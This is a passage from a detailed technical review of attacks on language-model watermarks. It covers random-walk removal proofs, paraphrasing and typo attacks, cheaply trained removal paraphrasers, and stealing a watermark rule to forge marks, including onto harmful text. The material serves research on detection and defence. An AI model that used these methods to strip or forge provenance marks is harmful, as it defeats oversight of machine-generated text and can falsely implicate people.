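The attack is a random walk through a network of all sufficiently good answers, in which two answers are linked if a single change leads from one to the other. The key influenced the starting answer, but it doesn't influence any later step because neither the judge nor the source of changes depends on it. After enough steps, the walk loses its connection with the starting answer, much as a deck of cards loses all trace of its original order after enough shuffles. The chance of being at any given answer then depends almost entirely on the network. The final text is therefore nearly independent of the key, as a human's text would be, so the detector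 reports a mark about as rarely as it does on unmarked text.

The theorem has three conditions. For any fixed text, a randomly chosen key must produce a false positive with probability at most ε_pos. The source of changes must preserve quality at least a fraction ε_pert of the time. Finally, the map must be irreducible, which means that the walk can get from any good answer to any other without passing through a worse one, and aperiodic, which means that it doesn't return to places in a fixed rhythm. The attacker then removes the mark without loss of quality with probability of about

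(1 − ε_pos) / 2

after a number of requests for changes on the order of t_max / ε_pert. Here t_max is the mixing time, the number of accepted steps the walk needs to forget its start. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the attack succeeds about 45% of the time. The factor of one half arises because Zhang and colleagues require a well-connected map only for answers of at least median quality, and about half of the model's answers start below that. If the map is also well connected at lower levels of quality, the probability approaches 1 − ε_pos.

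How long the walk takes is a separate matter. The standard bound on the mixing time is proportional to

1/(1 − g) × log(1/(π_min × ε_dist))

where ε_dist is how far from full independence the attacker will settle for, and π_min is the long-run probability of the least likely answer. The sheer number of good answers costs little, since even 2²⁰⁰ equally likely ones contribute only about 139 to the logarithm. The other factor depends on g, the second-largest eigenvalue of the walk's transition matrix in absolute value, which is close to 1 when the map has bottlenecks. Nobody can compute g for the set of all good essays on a topic, so the theorem gives no number of steps for real text.

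Zhang and colleagues defend the map with an argument from entropy. If a prompt has one correct answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, then every change lowers quality and the attack fails, but the provider cannot embed a mark either. They are right that a mark is possible only where many good answers exist, but the attacker must also be able to move between those answers in small steps without the quality ever dropping, while a marking scheme only has to select among them.

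### The attack on three real marks

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the attack on news continuations of about 200 tokens generated by Llama-2-7B. T5-XL, a much weaker open model, replaced short spans of text. The judge was a small reward model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, and GPT-3.5 checked for basic errors. After 200 to 300 steps, the average z-score had fallen from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list mark, from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram and from 3.5 to 0.7 for Exp. GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, compared the texts before and after. It strongly preferred the original only 7 to 9 percentage points more often than it strongly preferred the altered version.

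The weak model, T5-XL, could not have produced the final texts without the judge. When T5-XL wrote 40 continuations by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version every time.

Two features of the experiment make the attack look more effective than it is. The averages cover only texts from which the attack had removed the mark, so they don't show how often it failed. Zhang and colleagues also stopped many runs once the detector's score fell below 1.645, which a real attacker could do only with access to the detector or a good idea of its behavior. For an attacker without that knowledge, they proposed continuing until at least 70% of the words in a 500-word text had changed.

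The attack also preserves the text's quality but not its meaning. In one sports story, a football player traveled to Indianapolis by bus from the middle of Iowa. After the attack, the story said he drove there from Iowa City, and a quotation from him had changed too. A propagandist may not care about such details, but someone who needs an accurate summary of a report would have to check every fact again.

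### Unreliable judges and slow walks

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran the most direct test of the assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. They had Llama-3.1-70B write 270 watermarked texts, then attacked them with seven editing programs that changed anything from single words to whole documents.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that checking an answer is no harder than writing one, so even the watermarked model could serve as judge. Harel-Canada and colleagues collected human verdicts on 795 altered texts and compared them with the verdicts of automated judges. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, reached an F1 score of 77.4%, a measure that balances wrong approvals against wrong rejections. Human reviewers found about a quarter of the texts it approved worse than the original. For the cheaper judge that guided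 the attacks, the proportion was about a third. These judges date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to what newer models can do. Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that cheap reasoning models could make judges good enough.

An attacker may not need a judge for some kinds of text, such as program code. *Obfuscation* rewrites a program so that it looks different but does the same thing, and *Disappearing Ink* (2025) uses this to extend the random-walk proof to code. If a suitable set of rewriting rules exists, the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the precision the attacker wants.

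Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether the walk mixes, meaning that its result no longer shows which text it started from. They took two answers to the same prompt, altered one for up to 1,000 steps and asked a language model which answer the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. Llama-3.1-70B identified the origin in all but 53 of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the rest, so the walks had not mixed.

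Mixing guarantees that a watermark is removed, but the mark can disappear long before mixing is complete. Suppose a text has 200 places where either of two words would do, one green and one red, and each step picks a place at random and chooses its word again at random. Redrawing every place at least once takes nearly 1,200 steps on average, but the surplus of green words halves after about 138, enough to reduce a z-score of 8 to 4. At that point three quarters of the words are still the same as in the original, so anyone who compares the two texts can see where the altered one came from. In the sports story that Zhang and colleagues print, the score fell from 7.3 to 2.8 after 15 accepted changes.

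The removal rates are therefore better evidence than the tracing test. Averaged over all marks and editors, the attacks removed the mark from 26.1% of the texts. Human reviewers then judged whether the successful results were at least as good as the originals, which reduced the estimate to 10.5%. Since an attacker would not choose an average editor, the table shows the editor that did best against each mark after the human review. SIR bases its green list on the meaning of the preceding text, and Adaptive marks only high-entropy tokens.

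| Mark | Best editor | Removed at the end of the walk | Removed at the walk's lowest score | Removed at the end, quality intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Short spans | 32% | 38% | 23% |
| SIR | Single sentences | 75% | 88% | 49% |
| Adaptive | Whole document | 45% | 49% | 18% |

The fourth column applies to an attacker who can watch the detector's score and stop at the best moment. This advantage was largest for sentence-level edits to the green-list mark, where it raised removal from 57% to 89%. It explains part of the gap between these results and those of Zhang and colleagues. The last column is based on ten volunteers who read at most 20 texts for each combination. Harel-Canada and colleagues also used a demanding standard, counting a mark as removed only if the score fell within two standard deviations of the average for unmarked text. A provider that wants very few false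 positives would set a higher threshold, so more altered texts would pass as unmarked.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that the map is connected. If one good response to a story request resembles *Star Wars* and another resembles *The Lord of the Rings*, blends of the two would probably be muddled, and a strict judge would reject them. The good answers may then form islands that small steps cannot link. In that case the theorem fails as stated, but the attack might still work. If the walk mixes within its own island, the key can influence the final text only through the choice of island. With N islands, the probability of detection is at most N times the false-positive rate. For a thousand islands and a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, that is at most 3%. The objection is therefore serious only if there are very many islands or the walk mixes slowly inside them.

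### A ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues make no assumption about how an attacker edits. They compare the probability distributions of text from the model and text from human writers. The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common.

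A detector in effect picks a set of texts to flag. The share of model texts it catches therefore cannot exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV. Plotting the share caught against the false-positive rate gives the detector's ROC curve. The area under that curve, AUROC, is the AUC that An and colleagues reported, written as a fraction, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Adding up the best possible catch rate at every false-positive rate gives

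AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. At a false-positive rate of 1%, even the best detector would catch at most 21% of the model's texts. To catch 90% at that rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text shrinks as models improve, because a language model learns to imitate human text. As evidence, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group's name, and found that the output of larger versions of GPT-2 was closer to human web text. This evidence is weak because grouping tokens can hide differences, so the full texts may be further apart than the simplified ones.

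The bound has a more basic problem with watermarks, as Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge, because a marked model's output can be far from human writing in total variation (TV) even if it reads exactly like a person's. The original green-list detector detected 98.4% of marked texts with almost no expected false positives, which puts TV at 0.98 or more and the ceiling on AUROC above 0.999. The bound therefore hardly constrains a detector that has the key and an unedited text.

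Kirchenbauer and co-authors raised a related objection in a later paper. Software chooses tokens with a pseudorandom generator, so for a given seed the model can produce only one text per prompt, which a human would almost never write. TV is then nearly 1 with or without a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no efficient detector can exploit this difference without the seed, so their bound still holds with a negligible correction. That is a good answer for detectors that look for machine-like prose, but not for watermark detectors, which have the key that fixed the pseudorandom choices.

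The bound becomes relevant again after paraphrasing. TV is now the distance between a paraphraser's rewordings of a passage and human rewordings of it. The rate at which the detector flags the paraphraser's versions can exceed the rate for the human ones by at most TV. If TV is small, either the mark is gone or the detector also flags human text. But if a paraphraser keeps many of the marked phrases, its output is still far from what a human would write independently with the same content, however natural its sentences are. The corollary describes what a successful paraphraser would achieve, and only experiments can show whether a particular paraphraser achieves it.

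### More text restores some of the signal

The ceiling applies to one text at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can often examine many, such as all the posts from one social media account. If the samples are independent, the distance between the two collections grows with the number of samples n and approaches 1 exponentially fast, as long as the distance for a single sample is above zero. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC is on the order of

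(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

so halving the distance roughly quadruples the amount of text required.

For example, suppose a model uses one of two synonyms 55% of the time and human writers use it 45%. With a single choice, TV is 0.1 and the ceiling on AUROC is about 0.6. With 100 independent choices, TV is about 0.68 and the ceiling is 0.95. With 400, TV is about 0.96 and the ceiling exceeds 0.99.

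The group's experiments used ordinary detectors that do not rely on a watermark. Giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. Paraphrasing reduced another detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still improved as the texts got longer.

Sadasivan and colleagues objected that independent samples are often unavailable. A teacher can't ask a student for several more essays, and sentences within one document depend on each other. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their formula to dependent text, but it then needs more samples. Their reply therefore helps more when the checker has many texts. Suppose an attacker's edits reduce the share of green tokens to 52%, when chance would give 50%. An essay of 1,000 tokens would score only about 1.3 on average, while fifty posts of 200 tokens each, all marked with the same key, would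 together score about 4. A platform investigating an account could find a mark that a teacher with one essay would miss.

This works only while some of the mark remains. If a random walk has mixed, the share of green tokens is back at the chance rate, and more text doesn't help detection.

### How much removal costs, and who would pay

Neither proof establishes how much editing it takes to remove a watermark. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with *Watermarks in the Sand*, gives a threshold for marks that hide a secret code in the output. It proves that if the code uses q different symbols, no mark can reliably survive independent changes to more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols in it. Replacing every symbol with a random one changes that fraction on average, because each replacement has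 a 1/q chance of matching the original. The result is pure noise, which a sound detector must reject. For a code made of bits, the limit is one half. The paper also constructs codes that survive changes to any smaller fraction, so the limit is exact.

The threshold counts symbols of the hidden code, which need not correspond to words. Cropping and resizing an image flipped about half the bits in one image watermark without visible damage. Francati and colleagues note that removing a watermark from text usually takes extensive edits that alter the content.

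The random walk can be a slow and expensive way to make those edits. One of the document editors that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested took 213 seconds per step, or almost six hours for a 100-step run on a single text. To illustrate a patient attacker, Zhang and colleagues imagined a student with a week until the deadline and hundreds of dollars to spend on GPT-4 as the judge. They valued the walk because it works without any knowledge of the scheme, and never presented it as efficient.

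Other attacks give up that generality or its guarantees and need much less time or computation. In *Vaporizer* (2026), removal took about three to six minutes per text, and the more effective attacks did more damage to quality. *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* (2026) reports a method that mixes several models and outperforms the random walk on four of five schemes, using 1.0 to 2.4 times the computation of ordinary generation. The slow walks in the 2025 tests are therefore a reason to doubt that one attack, but they aren't evidence that removal must be slow.

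An attacker also needs a reason to start from marked text. Someone with an unmarked model of the same quality can have it write the answer instead, so Harel-Canada and colleagues count an attack as meaningful only if the attacker's own tools are much weaker than the marked model. The random-walk theorem matters most for people who want something only the marked model can write well and who know how to run other models on its output. Sadasivan and colleagues add that watermarking can prevent misuse only if all the major text generators use it.

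Many people who use a chatbot for an essay or a product review may copy the answer unchanged or edit only a few sentences. A weak watermark can survive this if the text is long enough. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks are useful against low-effort attackers and for keeping generated text out of training data, where nobody may be trying to remove the watermark.

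## Removal experiments: editing, paraphrasing and trained attackers

In 2023 a green-list watermark could survive a determined human rewrite if the text was long enough. Paraphrasing programs have since become much better at removing watermarks, and a small model trained for less than $10 can now remove them from nearly every text of about 500 tokens. Reported success rates vary widely, largely because researchers use different text lengths, thresholds and tests of quality.

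### When marks survived rewriting

In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) watermarked text from LLaMA-7B with a window of one token, green lists of a quarter of the vocabulary, and δ = 2. GPT-3.5 and DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, then each rewrote all of the text. For texts of about 200 tokens, the AUC fell from above 0.999 to between 0.85 and 0.95. For texts of 600 tokens, it stayed above 0.9, even though GPT-3.5 shortened them to about 300.

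People weakened the watermark more than the programs did. Fourteen graduate students rewrote watermarked answers to remove the watermark while keeping the length and meaning, and the best could win a $100 gift certificate. Their versions scored well on an automatic test of whether they kept the original meaning. The detector still found the watermark after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

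The mark survived because rewriters reuse names, long words and whole phrases from the original, which keep some of the surplus of green tokens. If rewriting leaves a green share of γ(1 + ε), the length needed to reach a score of z is

T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to z ≈ 4.3. With γ = 0.25, an 800-token text reaches that score if about 32% of its tokens are green. If rewriting leaves 29% green, the detector needs about 2,100 tokens, and at 26% it needs about 34,000. A slightly more thorough rewrite can therefore leave an essay or a product review too short for the detector to flag.

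### Changing words and characters

Replacing words with synonyms takes the least skill, but removing a watermark this way usually ruins the text. *RMCW* (2026) includes a news report in which a program replaced many words with entries from WordNet, a dictionary database. The program changed the preposition "at" to "atomic number 85", apparently because At is the chemical symbol for astatine.

Changing single characters is more effective than replacing whole tokens. In *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (2025, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used typos and lookalike letters to change how the detector divides words into tokens. A changed letter can split one token into three. With a window of one token, this affects four positions, while replacing the whole token would affect two.

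The group tested five watermarks on 100-token texts from OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B, using the thresholds the watermarks' designers recommend. Changing one character in 10% of the tokens, chosen at random, removed the green-list mark from 22–23% of the texts and SynthID's from 14–18%. Replacing the same share of tokens with synonyms removed the green-list mark from 2–14% of the texts and SynthID's from 7–11%. Changing one character in half the tokens removed both marks from at least 98% of the texts.

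Fifteen people rated the texts from 0 to 3 for grammar, correctness and fluency. The watermarked originals averaged 2.63, paraphrases 2.48, texts with altered characters 2.24 and texts with synonym substitutions 1.26.

An attacker who can see the detector's scores can choose more effective edits. Zhang and colleagues trained an imitation detector with up to 50,000 queries to the real one, then used the imitation to decide which tokens to alter. By changing at most 10% of the tokens, they removed the green-list watermark from 42–50% of the texts, SynthID's from 36–42% and Unigram's from 66–74%. The search took less than 30 seconds per text.

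A provider could correct spelling or replace unusual characters before checking for the mark. When the group adapted the edits to four such defenses, the edits still had an average success rate of between 63% and 70% across the five marks. But software can easily find lookalike letters in English prose, so a platform could treat them as a sign of tampering even when the mark is gone.

### Ten marks under the same attacks

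Comparing marks is difficult when each paper uses its own attacks. *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced WaterPark, a platform with ten marking schemes and twelve attacks, and set every detector to a false-positive rate of 1%. In the main test, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote conclusions for academic papers. For four of the schemes, the table gives the share of marked texts that the detector still identified. DIPPER was set to change 40% of the wording, and the last attack translated each text into French and back.

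| Mark | No attack | Synonyms | Typos | DIPPER | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99% | 89% | 22% | 49% | 22% |
| Unigram | 99% | 98% | 93% | 88% | 92% |
| Aaronson's rule | 100% | 99% | 96% | 56% | 67% |
| SIR | 98% | 44% | 32% | 30% | 0% |

Unigram survived DIPPER and translation best of these four because its green list never changes. Liang and colleagues reject an earlier benchmark's conclusion that this fixed list makes Unigram fragile.

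Edits that do little alone can do much more damage together. Adding typos to a text with swapped words lowered detection of Aaronson's watermark by 83 percentage points but of Unigram by only 8.

ChatGPT, a stronger paraphraser, defeated all of the schemes. For each scheme, the group asked it to paraphrase 100 texts that the detector had caught, keeping each at a similar length. One paraphrase cut detection below 30% for every scheme, and repeating the process a few times brought even the more resilient marks below 15%.

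More recent tests have produced mostly similar results. In *VOW* (2026), none of the marks remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 or the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was less thorough in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which tested a mark designed for models that send each token through only some of their components. After paraphrasing, the detector still caught 35% of texts from one marked model and 57% from another, while flagging at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts without the mark. The paraphrases scored 0.63 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones 1. Two separate answers to the same prompt scored only 0.13, so the paraphraser had kept much of the content.

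### Paraphrasers trained to remove marks

*Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, 2024) considers an attacker who knows how a watermarking scheme works but has no key, no access to the detector and no watermarked text from the provider. The attacker can still watermark text using a small open model and invented keys, then paraphrase it and check which paraphrases lose the watermark. The attacker uses these results to train the paraphraser to produce text that evades detection and still reads well.

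The practice keys differ from the provider's, so memorizing a green list would not help. The paraphraser has to learn edits that work against many keys, such as reusing fewer phrases and choosing less common wording. Preparing 7,000 training examples took less than five hours on one graphics processor, and training took about two more hours. The total cost was under $10.

The group tested the trained paraphrasers on texts of up to 512 tokens from Llama-2-13B, watermarked with four schemes that included the green list and Aaronson's rule. The false-positive rate was set at 1%. Paraphrasers evaded detection at least 96.6% of the time when trained against the same scheme, and at least 94.3% of the time when trained against a different one. The small difference suggests that hiding the choice of scheme gives a provider little protection if the scheme marks tokens in a broadly similar way to the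 one the attacker trained against.

Training the attacker clearly helped. On text that Llama-3.1-70B wrote under Aaronson's rule, simple word edits succeeded less than 20% of the time, while an untrained Llama-2-7B succeeded 62% of the time and GPT-3.5 86%. A trained Qwen2.5-7B reached 97%, with a slightly better quality score than GPT-3.5.

In one example, a marked passage about *Don Quixote* had 163 green tokens and 36 red ones, which gives z ≈ 9.0 when half the vocabulary is green. An untrained paraphraser's version had 125 green and 69 red, or z ≈ 4.0. The trained paraphraser's version had 81 green and 78 red, or z ≈ 0.2.

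Such a low score also weakens the case for relying on longer texts. Under the 2023 formula, a rewritten text is sure to become detectable at some length only if it keeps more green tokens than chance would produce. At about 500 tokens, the median text from the trained paraphraser had a p-value of 0.4, compared with 0.10 for the untrained one. In further tests against Unigram, the trained paraphrasers' texts typically scored around −1.

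The quality scores are less convincing than the evasion rates. Llama-3-8B, the main judge, graded each paraphrase as an answer to the original prompt without access to the watermarked text, so a fluent answer with changed facts could score well. For instance, the trained attacker's version of the *Don Quixote* passage leaves out the hero's original name, Alonso Quixano. Diaa and colleagues accept that such judges are imperfect, and they did not test code or question answering, where small changes may matter more.

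### Marking words or marking meaning

Designers have tried two ways of tying a watermark to meaning so that it survives paraphrasing. SIR's green list depends on the meaning of the preceding text, but the mark is still in the individual words, which a paraphrase can replace even if the list stays the same. SemStamp marks whole sentences. It divides possible meanings into regions and has the model regenerate each sentence until its meaning falls in an allowed region, so a paraphrase should usually stay in the same region.

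Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, tested both kinds alongside ordinary token marks. They also introduced KeyedLex, which chooses one of four green lists based on the previous sentence's grammar. Its detector tries all four lists, so it can often find the mark even after an edit changes that grammar.

The table shows how much of each detector's advantage over guessing remained after each edit to text from OPT-1.3B. A value of 100% means the edit did not weaken detection, and 0% means the detector did no better than guessing. The trained paraphraser, from Diaa and colleagues, was tuned against Unigram and then used on the other watermarks as well.

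| Mark | The marking rule depends on | DIPPER | Trained paraphraser | Punctuation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing, one fixed list | 92% | 85% | 99% |
| Green list | One preceding token | 82% | 63% | 99% |
| Green list | Four preceding tokens | 21% | 7% | 93% |
| SynthID | Several preceding tokens | 43% | 34% | 97% |
| SIR | Meaning of the preceding text | 76% | 77% | 99% |
| SemStamp | Meaning of sentences | 54% | Not tested | 0% |
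| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 62% | 47% | 52% |

Basing a watermark on meaning gave no general advantage. Unigram, which ignores meaning, kept more of its signal than SIR or SemStamp. Having a marking rule that rarely changes matters more here than basing the rule on meaning, but it also gives a forger more chances to learn the rule.

SemStamp fails completely without punctuation because its detector needs to know where each sentence begins and ends. Unpunctuated prose is of little use to most attackers, though, and a provider might repair it before checking for the mark. Paraphrasing is a more serious problem. Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAMARK* that a program that rewrites a whole paragraph can change the order of its sentences, which disrupts marks that use the sentence as their basic unit.

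SIR's results vary so much that no single test shows how robust it is. In WaterPark's main test, the detector identified 30% of SIR's texts after DIPPER changed 40% of the wording. In another WaterPark test, it identified 81% at the same setting but only 5% when DIPPER changed 60%. WaterPark covers three models and five kinds of text, which may explain part of the difference. The meaning-based watermark that An and colleagues trained on paraphrases did better, with an AUC of 0.95, but no one has yet shown how well it resists a paraphraser trained to remove it.

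### Why the success rates differ

Text length accounts for some of the disagreement. If 80% of the tokens are green and chance would give 50%, a 100-token text scores 6 and a 600-token text scores 14.7. Edits must destroy a third of the surplus green tokens to bring the short text down to the usual threshold of 4, but about 73% to do the same to the long text. Removal therefore looks easier in tests on 100 tokens than in tests on 600.

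The detection threshold can matter just as much. After random character changes to 10% of the tokens, 22% of the green-list texts from OPT-1.3B fell below the designers' threshold, yet the AUC was 0.999. Nearly all of the altered texts still scored higher than unmarked ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many of the missed texts but also produced more false positives.

Results for SynthID's method differ even more. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had first found it, whereas *Vaporizer* reports that its best paraphraser succeeded on only 14% of samples. The first test started with a weak signal, as the detector found the mark in only 20% of marked texts before any attack. *Vaporizer* counted a success only when the score fell below 0.5, which is about the average for unmarked text.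 Roughly half of unmarked texts would score above that threshold, so a paraphrase could count as a failure even if a practical detector would no longer flag it.

Results can also differ because studies use different baselines. Diaa and colleagues compared the scores of paraphrased texts with a fixed threshold, and their trained models evaded Unigram's detector. Carmona and colleagues used the same kind of paraphraser and found that Unigram kept 85% of its signal, but they paraphrased the unmarked texts too. If paraphrasing lowers all the scores, marked texts can fall below the threshold and still score higher than unmarked ones. People running a detector seldom know whether a text has been paraphrased, so the fixed threshold is closer to practice.

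Stricter quality tests can reverse the ranking of attacks. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested RLCracker, another trained paraphraser, on three watermarks that a model is instructed to add. With the loosest quality requirement, RLCracker succeeded about 98% of the time. Its success rate fell to 26–38% when its texts had to score at least 4 for coverage of the original content, and to 1–37% when they had to score at least 4.5. At 4.5, ordinary paraphrasing succeeded 37–54% of the time, so it did at least as well as RLCracker against all three watermarks.

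### Services with secret keys and thresholds

None of these experiments measured a removal rate for Claude or ChatGPT. Carmona and colleagues tested Google's public release of SynthID because the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI use are not public. A commercial service may use a different window, a stronger mark or a better scoring formula, and its model may have more or fewer plausible words to choose from. The provider may also refuse to judge short texts. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic says detection works poorly on small samples.

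Keeping the provider's key and detector secret offers limited protection against paraphrasing. The trained paraphrasers worked without access to either, and they also worked on schemes they had not been trained on. A stricter threshold would not help the provider, because if a text scores too low to be flagged at a false-positive rate of 1%, the same detector will also miss it at 1 in a million.

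But if the detector is secret, the attacker cannot confirm that a particular text is clean. If removal succeeds 95% of the time, one essay in twenty would still carry a detectable mark, and the student would not know which. A provider could also train its detector on paraphrased text. Diaa and colleagues recommend studying this defense but did not test it.

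## Forgery experiments: learning the secret rule from marked text

A paraphraser can remove a mark without knowing anything about the key, but someone writing new text with the mark has to know which tokens are green. *MarkSec* (2026), an evaluation of attacks on watermarks, therefore treats forgery as usually following watermark stealing, in which an attacker infers an approximate marking rule from the model's output. Piggyback forgery doesn't require stealing the rule, but the forger has to keep most of a genuine answer. With a stolen rule, the forger can mark any text, including text that the marked model would refuse to write.

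### Counting what the key favors

Stealing works because a green-list mark changes how often words appear. Suppose the green tokens hold a quarter of the probability at some position, and the provider adds δ = 4 to their scores. With γ = 0.25 as the green share of the probability, each green token becomes

e^δ / (1 − γ + γe^δ) ≈ 3.8

times as likely as before, and each red token only about 0.07 times as likely. If an unmarked model follows "the" with "old" ten times in every thousand, a marked model does so about 38 times when "old" is green after "the", and less than once when it is red. Anyone who has enough marked text, and some ordinary text to compare it with, can infer the colors of common continuations without the key.

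In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues used counts of this kind, restricted to pairs of common words, to compose a forged passage by hand. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, automated the process. For each token and context, they divided the token's frequency in marked text by its frequency in ordinary text. A high ratio suggested the token was green. They capped the ratios so that a few extreme values could not dominate, and ignored contexts with too few examples. The forger's own language model then generated text as usual, but with a boost for tokens with high ratios.

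### What $42 of queries bought

Jovanović and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the marking scheme and its settings but had no key, no access to the detector and no unmarked output from the provider's model. The attacker used ordinary text from a second open model instead. The attacker requested 30,000 responses of up to 800 tokens each from the provider's model, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. About 10,000 responses worked nearly as well.

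The group tested variants of the green-list scheme on two sizes of Meta's Llama model, with the watermark strength δ set to 4, twice the value in many of the original Maryland experiments. A stronger mark is easier to detect and also easier to learn. A forgery counted as a success only if a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 flagged it as watermarked and GPT-4 gave it an average score of at least 6.5 out of 10 for style, consistency and accuracy. The forgeries averaged about 450 tokens.

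The table gives results for the smaller Llama model, with Mistral-7B as the forger's model. Its last two columns show how often the paraphraser DIPPER removed the mark from long answers to creative-writing prompts, first alone and then with the stolen rule.

| Mark | Forged, creative writing | Forged, harmful requests | Removed by DIPPER | Removed with the stolen rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram, one fixed list | 79% | 85% | 11% | 94% |
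| Green list, one preceding token | 82% | 89% | 26% | 85% |
| Green list, sum of three preceding tokens | 54% | 63% | 79% | 98% |
| SelfHash | 81% | 83% | 2% | 90% |

SelfHash was the most surprising failure, because earlier work had considered it safe from forgery. Its rule draws on the three preceding tokens and the candidate token itself, so there are a huge number of possible contexts. But the scheme gives every token a number, and the rule depends only on the candidate and the lowest number among the four tokens. A token with a very low number therefore determines the rule for each candidate almost whenever it appears in the window. The attacker can combine all the contexts that contain that token and doesn't need to see the same three tokens together twice. When Jovanović and colleagues turned this pooling off, the attack's average success rate fell from around 80% to below 50%. The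 variant that adds up all three preceding tokens leaves less to pool, and it was the hardest to forge.

A rule learned from harmless answers also worked on harmful ones. The larger Llama model refused every harmful request in the test, while Mistral-7B refused only 4%, so a forger using Mistral could attach Llama's mark to text that Llama would not have produced. The group also used DIPPER to reword unmarked texts while adding the mark, with a success rate of at least 74% on two of the schemes. This is the most worrying version for individuals, because an accuser could add the mark to a reworded copy of an essay that a student really wrote.

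Two obvious countermeasures helped only a little. The first was lowering the detector's false-positive rate to 1 in a million, but between 64% and 79% of Mistral's SelfHash forgeries on two sets of prompts still succeeded. The second was having the provider pick one of four keys at random for each response. The forger then had a quarter as much text per key, but still succeeded 68% of the time on creative writing and 73% of the time on harmful requests.

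The quality test was lenient, however. One forged essay, about whether streaming video was a "sustaining" or a "disruptive" technology for Netflix, switched to calling the two views "sustainable" and "disturbing". It also described the company as investing in its "physical storefronts", although Netflix rented its DVDs by mail. GPT-4 gave the essay 10 out of 10 for accuracy and 9.67 overall. A careful reader might have doubted that a good model wrote it, but an automated detector would still have accepted it as the model's work.

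### One theft, two attacks

An attacker can use the same ratios to remove a watermark, by making a paraphraser avoid the tokens that look green. Jovanović and colleagues tried this on marked answers of more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which earlier work had found good marks hard to remove. Against SelfHash, DIPPER alone succeeded in 0% to 3% of cases. With the stolen rule it succeeded in 76% to 90%, and an automatic similarity test confirmed that these paraphrases kept the original meaning. Paraphrasing with ChatGPT succeeded in at most 20% of cases, and five rounds of DIPPER in at most 32%. In one example, DIPPER alone reduced a story's z-score from 29.9 to 6.9, still well above the usual threshold, while DIPPER with the stolen rule reduced it to 0.84.

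For an attacker who knows nothing about the rule, the table shows the usual tradeoff, in which a short window or a fixed list makes a mark harder to remove but easier to forge. DIPPER alone removed the mark based on three summed tokens 79% of the time, and the other marks at most 26% of the time. Once the attacker has learned the rule, those other marks lose most of that advantage. The short window or fixed list that was supposed to protect them from removal also made their rules learnable, which makes both removal and forgery easier.

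The results from Jovanović and colleagues show that a provider can't rely on an easily learned mark to resist removal, but none of the marks they tested resisted both forgery and removal. The mark based on summed tokens was still the hardest to forge and the easiest to remove, even when the attacker used the stolen rule. Their conclusion that the two kinds of resistance don't conflict therefore goes slightly too far.

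Stealing the secret rule also matters less for removal than it did in 2024. Paraphrasers trained on invented keys now remove nearly every mark from texts of about 500 tokens without querying the provider. A student who wants to remove the mark from an essay of that length has little reason to buy 30,000 responses first, but a forger still has to learn the provider's own rule.

### Marks that leave the probabilities unchanged

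Jovanović and colleagues suggested that schemes such as Aaronson's might be harder to steal, because their attack relies on changes in word frequencies, which these schemes are designed to avoid. But they noted that the frequencies stay the same only when averaged over all possible keys, and a provider uses one key or a few. A context that recurs under the same key therefore favors the same tokens each time.

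Reynolds, He and colleagues attacked a related scheme in *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025). The provider arranges the vocabulary in a secret order and keeps a repeating list of secret numbers between 0 and 1. The software adds up the tokens' probabilities in that order and picks the first token at which the total reaches the current secret number. If the number is random, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it.

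But each token the model chooses narrows the range of possible values for the secret number behind it. Suppose three tokens come in the order A, B, C, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. If the model outputs B, the secret number must lie between 0.3 and 0.8. If another response uses the same number and narrows it to between 0.6 and 0.9, the number must lie between 0.6 and 0.8. To find the secret order, Reynolds and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of tokens and used the results to sort the vocabulary.

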